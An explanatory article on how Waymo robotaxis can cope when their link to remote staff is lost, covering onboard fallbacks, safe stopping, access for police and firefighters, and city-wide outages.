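A lost connection is a fault that a computer can easily notice. The car and the control centre exchange short messages at fixed intervals, and if several in a row fail to arrive, the car can treat the link as lost. Its response must then work without outside help.

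The car must be able to brake and steer with its own sensors and computers. This should be possible, because remote staff normally advise Waymo's cars rather than drive them. Blasting News reports an average delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2 to 3.5 metres in that time, before anyone has looked at the picture.

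The vehicle must also have a fallback answer to every question it would normally send to a person. At a dark traffic signal, it can follow the rule for a four-way stop without asking for confirmation. If it can't tell whether a school bus has its stop arm out, it should wait, though it may block the road for a long time. Fallback answers will sometimes be wrong or slow, so the company has to test them separately from normal driving, with the link switched off.

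To get out of traffic, the car needs a stored map of suitable places to stop and enough battery charge to reach one. After a collision, it should stay where it is, because it has no way to confirm with anyone that nobody is underneath. Once it has stopped, passengers must be able to get out, and police or firefighters must be able to move the car without calling the company. In one of at least six cases that Blasting News describes, a California Highway Patrol officer drove a stuck Waymo to a car park about 30 minutes after the call.

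The company also has to plan for losing contact with many cars at once. It can limit how many operate in one district and store instructions in each car so that the cars don't all stop on the same main road. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. A closed-track test of one car can show that it parks when its link fails, but not whether several hundred cars in the same part of a city would find somewhere to park.
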